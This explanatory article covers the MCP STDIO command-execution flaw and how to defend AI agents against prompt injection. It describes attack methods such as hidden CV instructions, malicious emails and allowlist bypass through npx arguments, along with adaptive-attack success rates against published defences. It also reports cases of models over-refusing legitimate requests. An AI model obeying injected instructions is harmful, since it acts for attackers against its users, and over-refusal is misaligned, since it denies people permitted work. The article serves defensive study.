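Ten of these products appear in OX's main list of CVEs, which leaves out Letta and LangFlow. Makers had patched three of the ten and added a warning for one, while the makers of the other six had only received the report. The lists need careful reading because the main one gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same CVE number, while the advisory gives Jaaz its own, CVE-2026-30616. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* counts DocsGPT among the unpatched products, probably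 because the maker had fixed its own website before fixing the version that other people download.

OX's strongest evidence is that it ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers. Its larger numbers are weaker evidence. The "150 million downloads" in its headline appears to combine the downloads of three packages. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a post on a security blog, lists 73 million for MCP's Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a total of 152 million. This total doesn't measure installations, because automated builds download the same package repeatedly and one installation of FastMCP can count twice, since it depends on the official kit. OX found 7,374 vulnerable servers with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, but the 200,000 in many headlines is an estimate.

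Other researchers had already reported the same weakness one product at a time. OX lists five earlier CVEs, reported in 2025 and 2026, in products such as LibreChat and Cursor. In all five, untrusted input reaches an MCP STDIO command, but a CVE number doesn't link a flaw to others with the same cause. OX found the pattern by tracing the command through the source code. In LangFlow, Fay, Bisheng and LangBot, the command reaches the same function in the official Python SDK.

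### The odds of fixing the same thing 200 times

OX says that it found the pattern in more than 200 open-source projects. Suppose that exactly 200 projects must each add the same safeguard, and that each one gets it right with a probability of 95%. The expected number that remain unsafe is

200 × 0.05 = 10

and the probability that all 200 are safe is

0.95^200 ≈ 0.000035, or about 0.00004.

If developers were more careful and succeeded 99% of the time, the expected number of unsafe projects would fall to two, but the chance that all are safe would still be only 13%. The success rate would have to be about 99.65% for an even chance that all are safe. The OX list gives little reason to assume even 95%, although it records who had responded by the time OX wrote it, not who could have written a good safeguard.

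The second formula assumes independence, which means that one project's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The expected number of ten doesn't need that assumption, but the 0.00004 does. Failures in real projects are not independent. The Flowise and Upsonic teams both knew the risk and wrote an allowlist, which limits the programs users can start, but they made the same mistake. Both lists permitted npx, a tool for running other packages, so OX could bypass both by putting the forbidden command in npx's arguments.

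In the extreme case, all 200 projects copy one safeguard from the same tutorial. If it has a 95% chance of being right, there is a 95% chance that every project is safe and a 5% chance that none is. The expected number of unsafe projects is still ten, but the failures now happen together, and an attacker who finds the flaw can exploit it in every project. A fix in the shared component also works or fails for every project at once. It is still worth having because experts can test one safeguard far more thoroughly than each of 200 teams could test its own.

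### Four proposed changes, and Anthropic's answer

OX asked Anthropic, which created MCP and still maintains the official kits, to deal with the cause upstream, meaning in the component that the other products depend on. flyingpenguin lists four proposals:

- *Manifest-only execution*: the application names a server, and the kit looks up its command in a fixed list (the manifest). A user can choose from the list but cannot add to it.
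- *A command allowlist*: the kit refuses to start high-risk programs by default.
- *A "dangerous mode" flag*: a developer has to set an explicit option before a command can contain changeable parts.
- *Marketplace verification*: sites that distribute MCP servers require a security manifest signed by a developer whose identity they have checked.

Anthropic declined all four. Its best technical argument, as summarized in VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, is that cleaning up the commands would either break STDIO or move the malicious code one layer down. A software developer commenting on the Tom's Hardware article explained the second possibility. Someone who publishes a malicious MCP server controls both the command and the program it starts, so if the kit accepts only harmless commands, they can put the harmful code in the program.

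That argument is correct for marketplaces. OX submitted a harmless test server to 11 of them, and nine published it. No check on the starting command would have made those nine safer. But the argument doesn't cover LangFlow, where the attacker supplies a command but has no server on the machine. With manifest-only execution, a visitor could have started only the servers the operator had already listed. An allowlist in the kit would be weaker, for the reason Flowise and Upsonic discovered.

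The flag is harder to judge. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told TechTalks in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that MCP could block arbitrary commands by default and stay just as useful, because developers who need them could set the flag. But the kit receives the same text whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Without a list of approved commands to check that text against, the kit would have to require the flag for every local server, and OX's own example sets it for a fixed, harmless command. Many developers would probably add the flag out of habit, but auditors could still search a company's code for it and check each use.

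Accounts conflict on whether Anthropic called the existing design secure in its reply to OX. OX, which contacted the company on 7 January 2026, paraphrases the reply as calling STDIO a secure default and leaving developers to check the input. VentureBeat responds that this wording is OX's and that the only word Anthropic put on record was "expected". flyingpenguin prints a longer reply to OX containing the words "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". Anthropic therefore probably used the phrase in correspondence but not in public. But the evidence is second-hand, and flyingpenguin's author promotes his own tool as the remedy. VentureBeat found no public statement from Anthropic and got no answer to its questions.

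STDIO is close to secure by default for someone running a desktop application, because it starts nothing until that person or the developer configures a server. It is not secure by default for a developer building a web application, since the kit accepts a visitor's text as readily as a fixed command and the code contains no warning about the difference. The developer can therefore make the product unsafe without deciding to.

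### Other files that run commands

The best-argued defence of MCP came from Hirschberg (2026), chief technology officer of the security company ARMO. In *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"*, Hirschberg accepts that OX's CVEs are real and that the products had bugs, but objects to calling the design a flaw. Hirschberg points out that developers' computers are full of configuration files containing commands that some tool will run. Jupyter, which many data scientists use, has started programs from such files since about 2015. The version control system Git runs scripts called hooks from a folder inside each project.

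Git's hooks are not considered a vulnerability in themselves. In 2024, however, researchers found that a specially crafted repository could write its own hook while a user was cloning it. That flaw received a CVE because it let an outsider's input reach a file that only the owner should control. By the same test, LangFlow's mistake was letting visitors write the command, and the SDK that ran it was working normally.

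Hirschberg proposes comparing the trust gate on each kind of file, meaning whatever has to happen before its commands run:

| File or folder | Trust gate | Hirschberg's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Settings file of direnv, which prepares a project's environment | The user approves the exact contents, and any edit needs a new approval | Strong |
| Tasks in the VS Code editor | The user trusts the folder once | Medium |
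| MCP servers in Claude Desktop and Cursor | The user approves each server and restarts the application | Medium |
| Install scripts in npm, the JavaScript package manager | None unless the user switches scripts off | Weak |
| Start-up command of a Dev Container, a packaged development environment | None | None |
| Plugin folder of Docker's command-line tool | None | None |

The comparison works well for desktop tools. It applies less well to LangFlow, whose servers had nobody present to approve anything, and Windsurf ran its new command without the approval that the table lists for Claude Desktop and Cursor. Long use also doesn't make a pattern safe. Hirschberg himself cites Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm install scripts in September and November 2025 and reached more than 795 packages. The distinction between the kit and the product also identifies only who made the mistake.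 Someone else may be able to prevent it more easily, which was CISA's argument for having manufacturers remove root causes.

OX and Hirschberg agree more than their titles suggest. The design of all these files assumes that a person reads them before a tool runs them, which is no longer true when an AI agent can edit them. An agent that follows instructions hidden in a web page can write to any file in the table, so Hirschberg concludes that all of them need stronger gates and recommends direnv's method. When the user approves a file, direnv stores a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. Before running the file again, direnv recalculates the hash and asks the user again if even one character has changed.

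In Windsurf, this would have blocked the new command until somebody approved it. But the fingerprint covers the configuration file, not the program it names, so an attacker can alter "myapp.py" without triggering an approval request. The method also fails if the agent can record an approval itself or if the user doesn't read the request, and people who see many requests tend not to read them.

### What MCP's maintainers have changed

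The maintainers have mostly changed documentation. flyingpenguin reports that after OX's first report, Anthropic added advice to the project's security file to use STDIO adapters "with caution". As of July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that the kit protects neither client nor server from a malicious partner on a STDIO connection, that the transport "is not a sandbox" and that anyone running servers with reduced privileges must enforce the isolation. The project also now has a written procedure for shared causes in its own code. When someone reports a flaw in one official kit, its maintainers check whether the others have it, so that the fixes can be released together.

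The Model Context Protocol project released a new version of its specification on 28 July 2026. The client still launches the server as a subprocess, and the rules in *stdio* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) include no manifest, allowlist or dangerous-mode flag. The release concentrated on other problems. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists the removal of sessions from connections over the web as the first major change.

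Model Context Protocol's *MCP client security requirements for local server*, which predates the dispute, requires an application with one-click installation of local servers to show the user the exact, full command and get consent before running it. This protects people installing a server on their own computers. It doesn't protect a web application that accepts a command from a visitor, because the visitor would consent to running it.

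The Security Interest Group, which the project set up on 13 June, is considering how a client can verify the programs it starts and whether a change to an approved server should require a new approval. Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter* listed both as open items without a named champion, although a related proposal on checking servers before admitting them had reached the draft stage. Meanwhile, the default is spreading. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that downloads of the kits recently passed 400 million a month, four times the figure at the start of the year.

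### One unsafe function in several inference servers

Even if a maintainer agrees to fix flawed code, the fix may not reach other products that copied it. In November 2025, the security company Oligo Security reported the same flaw in several inference servers, the programs that run AI models and answer requests to them. Their parts exchange messages across machines, and the unsafe versions used a convenient function that receives a message and converts it into a Python object with a tool called pickle. Loading a pickle can run code contained in it, so anyone who could reach the port that received these messages could take over the server.

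Oligo had first found the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack, and Meta corrected it in October 2024 by changing the message format to JSON, which carries only data. The same pattern then turned up in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. In some cases the code showed how the flaw had spread. SGLang's developers noted in a comment in the vulnerable file that they had adapted it from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed from both projects.

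Meta's fix protected none of these projects because none of them received Meta's updates. Each had to find and remove its own copy of the flawed code. By the time of Oligo's report, NVIDIA and Modular had fixed theirs, vLLM had made a newer engine without the flaw its default, SGLang's fix was incomplete, and Sarathi-Serve had no fix. A team that finds such a flaw should search for the code itself, because a dependency list shows which packages a product uses but not which lines someone pasted in.

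### Choosing where to fix a flaw

Suppose the builder of the office assistant learns that employees can add MCP servers through a web form, and that the form passes any command to the official kit. The builder can decide where the fix belongs in five steps:

1. *Contain the danger first.* Switch off the form, take it off the internet or run the servers in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions. This buys time wherever the cause turns out to be.
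2. *Follow the input to the line that does the harm.* Here it runs from the form through the assistant's code to the kit's function for starting a server. Note who maintains each part.
3. *Look for the same flaw elsewhere.* Search the CVE records for other products that use the component, and search public code for copies of the harmful lines. If only one product is affected, fix it there and stop.
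4. *Ask who has the information that a safeguard needs.* Only the assistant's builder knows whether a command came from an administrator or a stranger. Only the kit's maintainers can protect builders who never think about the question. If both are true, both should act.
5. *Compare the upstream fix with what it would break.* Include the time it needs to reach users, and keep the local safeguard at least until then.

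The steps lead to different answers for different flaws:

| Flaw | Where to fix it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LangFlow gives session tokens to visitors without a login | Locally | The mistake is in LangFlow's own code |
| A malformed file takes over a PDF library | Upstream, with a temporary block on attachments | No correct use of the library needs the faulty behaviour |
| A web form passes a stranger's command to the MCP kit | Both | The product knows the source of the command, and the kit sets the default |
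| An inference server contains copied message-handling code | In every copy, and in the original | Correcting the original prevents new unsafe copies but repairs no old ones |

The local fix for the web form is to replace free text with a list of administrator-approved servers and to enforce that list on the back end. DocsGPT and Letta had left STDIO out of their settings pages, but their back ends still accepted it. Filtering the text is a poor substitute, as Flowise found. When OX reported the weakness to other makers, some replied that a sandbox already confined the commands. OX agreed that this protects other users' data but said an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or disguise the source of other traffic.

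### What an upstream change breaks

An upstream change also affects people who were using the component safely. If MCP's kits accepted only commands from a manifest, every application that lets users add their own local servers would need a new way to register them. An allowlist would block servers that start with an unusual program, including any that a company wrote and compiled itself. A required flag would stop existing applications from connecting until someone edited each one.

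In announcing the July release, Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that developers who relied on session identifiers will have migration work, and promises that three deprecated features will keep working for at least twelve months. If the maintainers retired the present STDIO behaviour on the same terms, new applications could be safe at once, but old ones could keep the unsafe default for another year. A quicker change would remove the vulnerability sooner but break more products without warning. Making the safe behaviour the default, with a temporary, clearly named option to restore the old one, would reduce the damage, though developers in a hurry will use that option.

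Each product contains the version of the kit that its builder chose, so an upstream fix would not "instantly" protect every product, contrary to OX's description. SoftwareSeni's *The By Design Architectural Flaw and Why Patching Won't Solve MCP Security* points out that products built on older versions stay exposed after the kit is corrected. The new kit would reach users with the same delays as any other library patch. However, 200 teams would be installing one tested safeguard instead of each inventing their own, and the next project to use the kit would start with it.

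## Why an AI model cannot be patched like a program

An AI model is also a shared component, so the developer that trained it is the obvious one to correct its weaknesses. A maintainer of the official MCP kit can find the function that starts a local server in the source code and rewrite it, but a trained model has no such function to rewrite.

Suppose the PDF library reads an image's length from a file and copies that many bytes into memory without checking that they fit. The maintainers can patch this with one line that rejects the file if the image is too long. They can read the corrected function, see which other parts of the library depend on it and run their existing tests to confirm that normal files still open. An attacker can vary the file endlessly, but the new line will reject every oversized image.

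Suppose an email from a stranger gets the office assistant to forward a contract. That behaviour comes from the model's parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusted together. Engineers have no reliable way to find the few that are responsible and correct only those. Checking a repair is also harder than in an ordinary program, because a model's output is usually partly random, so the same email can fail nine times and work the tenth.

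Drawing on a workshop of security and machine-learning specialists, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that removing a vulnerability from a model may require expensive retraining, or may not be feasible at all. They expected organisations to leave more systems running with known vulnerabilities and to focus on reducing the risk. In practice, developers train the model further, put a filter around it or change its instructions.

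### Training the model further

Further training changes the model itself. The developer gathers examples of the unwanted behaviour, such as emails with hidden commands, and the responses it prefers, then adjusts the parameters until the model gives those responses more often. Every product that moves to the new version gets the improvement. It may extend to attacks outside the examples, but the developer can't tell how far, because no test covers every possible input. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the request came in an image. The paper comes from Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses.

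A model uses the same parameters for every task, so changing them to fix one behavior can make another worse. Musser and colleagues warned that retraining for security may make a model worse at harmless work. A common form of this is over-refusal, in which the model turns down legitimate requests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. In contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison but refused malicious requests least often, according to Anthropic's *System Card* for the model (2026).

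A model that refuses more malicious requests does not always refuse more harmless ones. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious coding requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5. In a separate test, it wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests, down from 3.05%. The two models differ in many ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of a single repair.

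An upgrade made for other reasons can also bring back an old weakness. According to the personal site cozypet, Anthropic itself described Opus 4.8 as somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, including against prompt injection. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a similar admission from OpenAI. Before releasing those two models in November 2026, the company adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse, because they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a user's own attempt to make a model break its developer's rules, whereas prompt injection usually comes from a third party. Builders therefore have to test again after every model update.

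Some copies never receive the new training. Musser and colleagues note that if a company has downloaded a model and adapted it to its own documents, a correction to the original may not work on its copy. That company is in much the same position as the projects that pasted in vLLM's message-handling code.

### Filtering what goes in and out

A filter examines the text entering or leaving a model without changing the model itself. It is often a second, smaller model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The developer can retrain and replace the filter without risking the main model's other abilities, so this repair is quicker and safer than retraining the main model. But the main model remains just as vulnerable to any attack that gets past the filter.

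Filters can interfere with legitimate use. Claude Fable 5 has strict filters against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, which send suspect requests to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered one the day after the model's release in June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic has since recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and considers the safeguards equally robust. If they are, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

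Prompt injection is harder to filter because an email that asks the reader to forward a file may be an attack or a normal request from a colleague. Suppose the office assistant reads 10,000 emails a day, ten of them malicious, and a filter catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Each day it stops nine attacks, lets one through and holds up about 100 harmless emails. The builder can loosen the filter to hold up fewer harmless emails, but more attacks will then reach the model.

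### Changing the instructions

The easiest repair is to add a sentence to the system prompt. This takes effect at once and needs no training, but it changes only the product that uses that prompt.

Even a company that owns an AI model may rely on endpoint-level patching, as Anthropic's practice shows. When its tests of Claude Mythos 5 found problems in areas such as child safety, Anthropic dealt with most of them by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat site, and planned to correct the training in later models. For Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions on claude.ai made the model handle harmful requests better than it did without a system prompt through the API, the interface other companies' software uses to access the model. Developers who use the API don't receive those instructions, so they have to discover the problem and write their own.

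New instructions also have side effects. If the builder tells the office assistant never to forward documents, it may refuse to send out an agenda that its user wants to share. If the builder adds "unless the user asks", an attacker only has to write an email that looks like a request from the user.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on websites. Many websites build a database command by inserting what a visitor typed into a line of SQL, the standard language for querying databases. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database may run it. Parameterised queries prevent this completely. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text as a value even if it looks exactly like a command.

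David C, a technical director at the UK NCSC, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (NCSC, December 2025) that a model does not separate instructions from data. His example is a recruitment system that asks a model to score each CV. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the system to approve them for interview. The builder thinks of the scoring request as the instruction and the CV as data, but the model receives both as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates which token is likely to come next. A label such as "the following text is only data" adds more tokens to the same sequence. It can change how likely the model is to follow the hidden sentence, but it can't guarantee that the model won't.

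For this reason, David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed. All three repairs try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways.

One approach is to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary one, but a model remains confusable, so the builder has to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If the system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor place to use a model.

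The argument shows that current models give no guarantee of ignoring hidden commands, but a model without any formal boundary could still ignore them nearly every time. How often models fail can only be determined by measurement, and the result depends heavily on who is attacking.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

A developer can measure a defence by running a fixed list of known attacks and counting how many succeed. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but a real attacker who fails will try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each defence. Some of the defences targeted jailbreaks and others prompt injection, and the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

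The measure was the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker achieved the goal:

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| | RPO, a prompt optimised to resist known attacks | 96% to 98% |
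| Further training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, which tests whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading the text | Every case tested |
| | MELON, which repeats the task without the user's request and compares the model's actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

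Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a selection of the cases, the fixed attacks never succeeded, automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time, and the contestants, taken together, succeeded in every case.

The attackers could refine their text with a great deal of computing power and, against the filters, could see the filter's confidence in each verdict, so a rate of 95% doesn't mean that 95 emails out of 100 would take over an assistant. The rates in different rows also come from different tests and can't be used to rank the defences, and the models tested were those of 2025. But the gap between 2% and 96% for the same defence is too large for these caveats to explain, so a buyer should give little weight to a success rate measured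 only with fixed attacks.

Many of the texts that got past the filters didn't look harmful, so a stricter setting would also have blocked more legitimate text. Training on known attacks gave little protection against new ones. Nasr and colleagues conclude from earlier work on image recognition that such training helps only if it keeps generating new attacks against the model as it learns, and even then only against similar attacks. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

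### Prompt-injection rates in 2026

The newest models resist prompt injection better than the ones in that study. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, matched or outperformed Opus 5 in every prompt-injection test the company published, although it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, from the same month, as "significantly more robust" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

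Both predecessors appear in a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm that tests AI models. It contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which cover coding, the use of tools and the operation of a graphical screen. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* give the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

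| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

This appears to be a fixed collection of attacks, so the rates could be higher for an attacker who adapts. They also depend on the attack's route. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 tests of Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with added safeguards. In October, attacks through graphical screens made up most of the successful attacks on Haiku 5.5 in Gray Swan's benchmark.

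OpenAI's results vary in the same way. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol against automated attacks made directly through the chat, and higher rates for attacks through tools and outside content. The security vendor NeuralTrust quotes a perfect robustness score of 1.000 for attacks through connectors, which are ready-made links to other services, but 0.910 for attacks through function calls, which let a model run a builder's own code. The office assistant reads strangers' emails and calls functions that its builder wrote, so the 0.05% rate is little guide to how often it would fail.

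The most encouraging result comes from Anthropic's test of Opus 5 in a web browser with two added safeguards, one that scans incoming text for hidden commands and another that reviews risky actions before they happen. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. Without the safeguards, the success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5. This is good evidence that the rate with safeguards is low, but not that it is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of what the product will face, a true rate of up to about 2.3% would be consistent with the result at the 95% confidence level. The result also can't be credited to the model alone, because one of the safeguards reviews the model's actions rather than the text it reads.

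### What 500 attempts do to a rate of 0.5%

An attacker can send many emails, so a low rate for one attempt may give little protection. Suppose that an attack succeeds 0.5% of the time. Each attempt then fails with a probability of 0.995, and if the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 500 succeeds is

1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 0.92

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts and a 92% chance in 500. Halving the rate to 0.25% lowers the chance over 500 attempts only to about 71%. To lower it to 1%, the developer would have to cut the rate to about 0.002%, or one in 50,000.

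Real prompt injection attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which one attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in about 38% of cases after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed early, so later attempts are made on the hard ones, much as the machines that are slow to be patched dominate the last months of a patching campaign. In the extreme case, a 0.5% average could come from 200 situations, with the attack always working in one and never in the other 199. Someone who picks a situation at random and attacks it 500 times would then have a 0.5% chance of success, not 92%. These cases can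 have the same average, so a developer should publish the success rate after many attempts as well as the rate for one.

Attempts can also depend on each other, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the 400th attempt than on the first. This is how attackers broke the defences in the 2025 study. But David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their text, so failed tool calls in the logs may alert defenders to an attack before it works.

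If the 500 attempts are the same email sent to 500 companies that rent the same model, the results will tend to be similar, like those of the 200 projects that copied one safeguard. The email may harm none of the companies, or hundreds of them on the same day.

### Reasons to expect improvement

Success rates have fallen quickly for both fixed and adaptive attacks. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, with 200 attempts in each scenario, adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. At the lower rate, attackers need more attempts to succeed, which gives the defender more failures to notice. The decline has not been steady, since Opus 4.8 was less resistant than Opus 4.7, but a builder who uses a current model is much better protected than one still using a model from 2025.

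A hosted model also avoids much of the patch gap. When a developer corrects a model or filter on its own servers, every customer using that version gets the correction at once, without installing anything. Within days, Fable 5 was answering the question about protein normally, while the organisations in Verizon's study typically took weeks to patch a flaw. But the advantage applies only to copies the developer runs, and a bad update reaches all those customers just as fast.

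Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to become like the buffer overflow, which still exists but is now largely contained. The oversized image in the PDF library caused a buffer overflow, in which data runs past the space reserved for it. Such flaws once gave attackers an easy way into many programs. David C's argument exposes a gap in the comparison. Some modern processors can tag memory by its purpose and enforce the separation whatever the data contains, but nobody has an equivalent for the tokens inside a model. The two forecasts are compatible only if the containment comes mostly from the software around the model.

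David C also draws a warning from SQL injection. Researchers described the flaw in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010. Even though it had a complete remedy, it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made it rare.

### What a designer may assume

The builder of the office assistant can assume that a good current model will follow its instructions in ordinary use and ignore most hidden commands. It is worth choosing the model carefully, because in Gray Swan's benchmark an attacker with 15 attempts was ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. Filters and careful instructions are also worth having, as long as the builder counts the legitimate work they block.

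The builder can't assume that a published attack success rate applies to an assistant with different tools and a different prompt, or that the next version of the model will be as resistant as the current one. The builder also can't treat a rate above zero as the chance of a successful attack over a year, because the attacker decides how often to try.

The safest planning assumption is that some email will eventually control the assistant's next action. David C measures the possible damage by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. If the assistant can read every mailbox and send mail to anyone, an attacker could read the company's mail, and only limits outside the model can prevent this.

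## Designing a system that stays safe when its model is deceived

If a message will eventually control a model's next action, the builder has to decide beforehand what that action can be. Suppose an online shop runs a support agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their accounts and issues refunds. In the first version, the agent can look up any customer, email any address and refund up to $500 at a time to any card, and the software ends each run after 50 tool calls.

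These illustrative limits determine the most damage one malicious message can do. If the attacker gets the agent to use all 50 calls for refunds, the shop loses 50 × $500 = $25,000. If the attacker wants data instead, the agent can look up 49 customers and use the last call to email their records out. A more resistant model makes both outcomes less likely but doesn't reduce the maximum damage.

The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, May 2026) argues that builders should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Limits in the surrounding software then contain a model that makes a mistake on its own as well as one that an attacker has deceived. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the model to a computer user who falls for a phishing email, a mistake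 that should not compromise the operating system. OpenAI likewise advises businesses to use permission controls that still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

### From a list of inputs to a redesign

The design procedure starts with a list of everything the model reads and everyone who can write to it:

| What the model reads | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Messages and attachments | Any customer, and the authors of any text a customer pastes or forwards |
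| Account records | Staff, but customers write their own names and delivery notes |
| Tracking updates | The courier |
| Help pages | The shop's staff |
| Case notes from earlier conversations | The agent, drawing on all of the above |

A customer can type an instruction to the model into the delivery notes of an account record, even though the record looks like internal data. Case notes are also risky, because an instruction that gets into them can reappear weeks later in another conversation.

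The next step is to list every action the agent can take. This one can look up accounts, issue refunds, send replies and write case notes. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) analyse a furniture shop's support chatbot and point out that a reply can leak data through a link that the customer clicks, or through an image that loads from an address containing the data.

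The builder then checks the two lists for the combination that *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies as dangerous: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three, such as the refund agent, can read a malicious instruction, collect the data and send it to the attacker.

Finally, the builder removes one of the three or puts a fixed control between them, meaning ordinary code that applies the same rule whatever the model writes. The shop can't remove the untrusted content, because reading strangers' messages is the agent's job. It can restrict everything else:

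| Action | First version | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an account | Any customer | Only the customer who is logged in |
| Issue a refund | Up to $500 each time, to any card | At most the price paid, to the original card, up to $100 per customer in 30 days; staff decide on anything more |
| Send a reply | To any address, with links and images | To the address on the account, in plain text |
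| Write a case note | Free text | An order number, plus a reason and an outcome from fixed lists |

One malicious message can now cost the shop at most $100 in automatic refunds, and it can't expose another customer's records. Staff can still approve a larger refund by mistake, so they should see the order record, not just the agent's summary.

The $100 limit applies to each customer, so an attacker with 200 accounts and a real purchase on each could still take $20,000. The same 200 messages could have taken $5 million from the first version. The shop could also limit automatic refunds to a total of $2,000 a day. But then 20 false claims of $100 would use up the allowance, and for the rest of the day every honest customer would have to wait for a member of staff.

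### The Rule of Two and its critics

Willison's combination covers stolen data but not stolen money. An attacker who gets the first version to refund a card of their choice needs no private data at all. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case as well. It recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
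- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have human supervision or "another reliable means of validation". Meta gives the example of an email assistant, which could read messages only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or get a person's approval before sending a draft to anyone other than a trusted recipient.

The refund agent's first version clearly breaks the rule, but the redesign is harder to classify. Its replies go only to the account's owner, yet it still changes state by paying out $100 without human approval. It complies only if the checks on the payment count as reliable validation. The checks reliably verify the amount and the card, but they can't establish whether the goods arrived damaged. The shop has accepted a small, bounded loss, but the rule makes no allowance for this because it doesn't take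 amounts into account.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and changes state can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers every sensitive system, not only private data, so an agent without it can only change things that don't matter. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the rule then relies on the builder correctly judging which systems are sensitive.

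Meta's rule lets an agent start a new session with an empty context, but free-text case notes could carry a malicious instruction into that session. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says that a compliant design can still fail if a user approves a warning without thinking.

### Three limits and the software that enforces them

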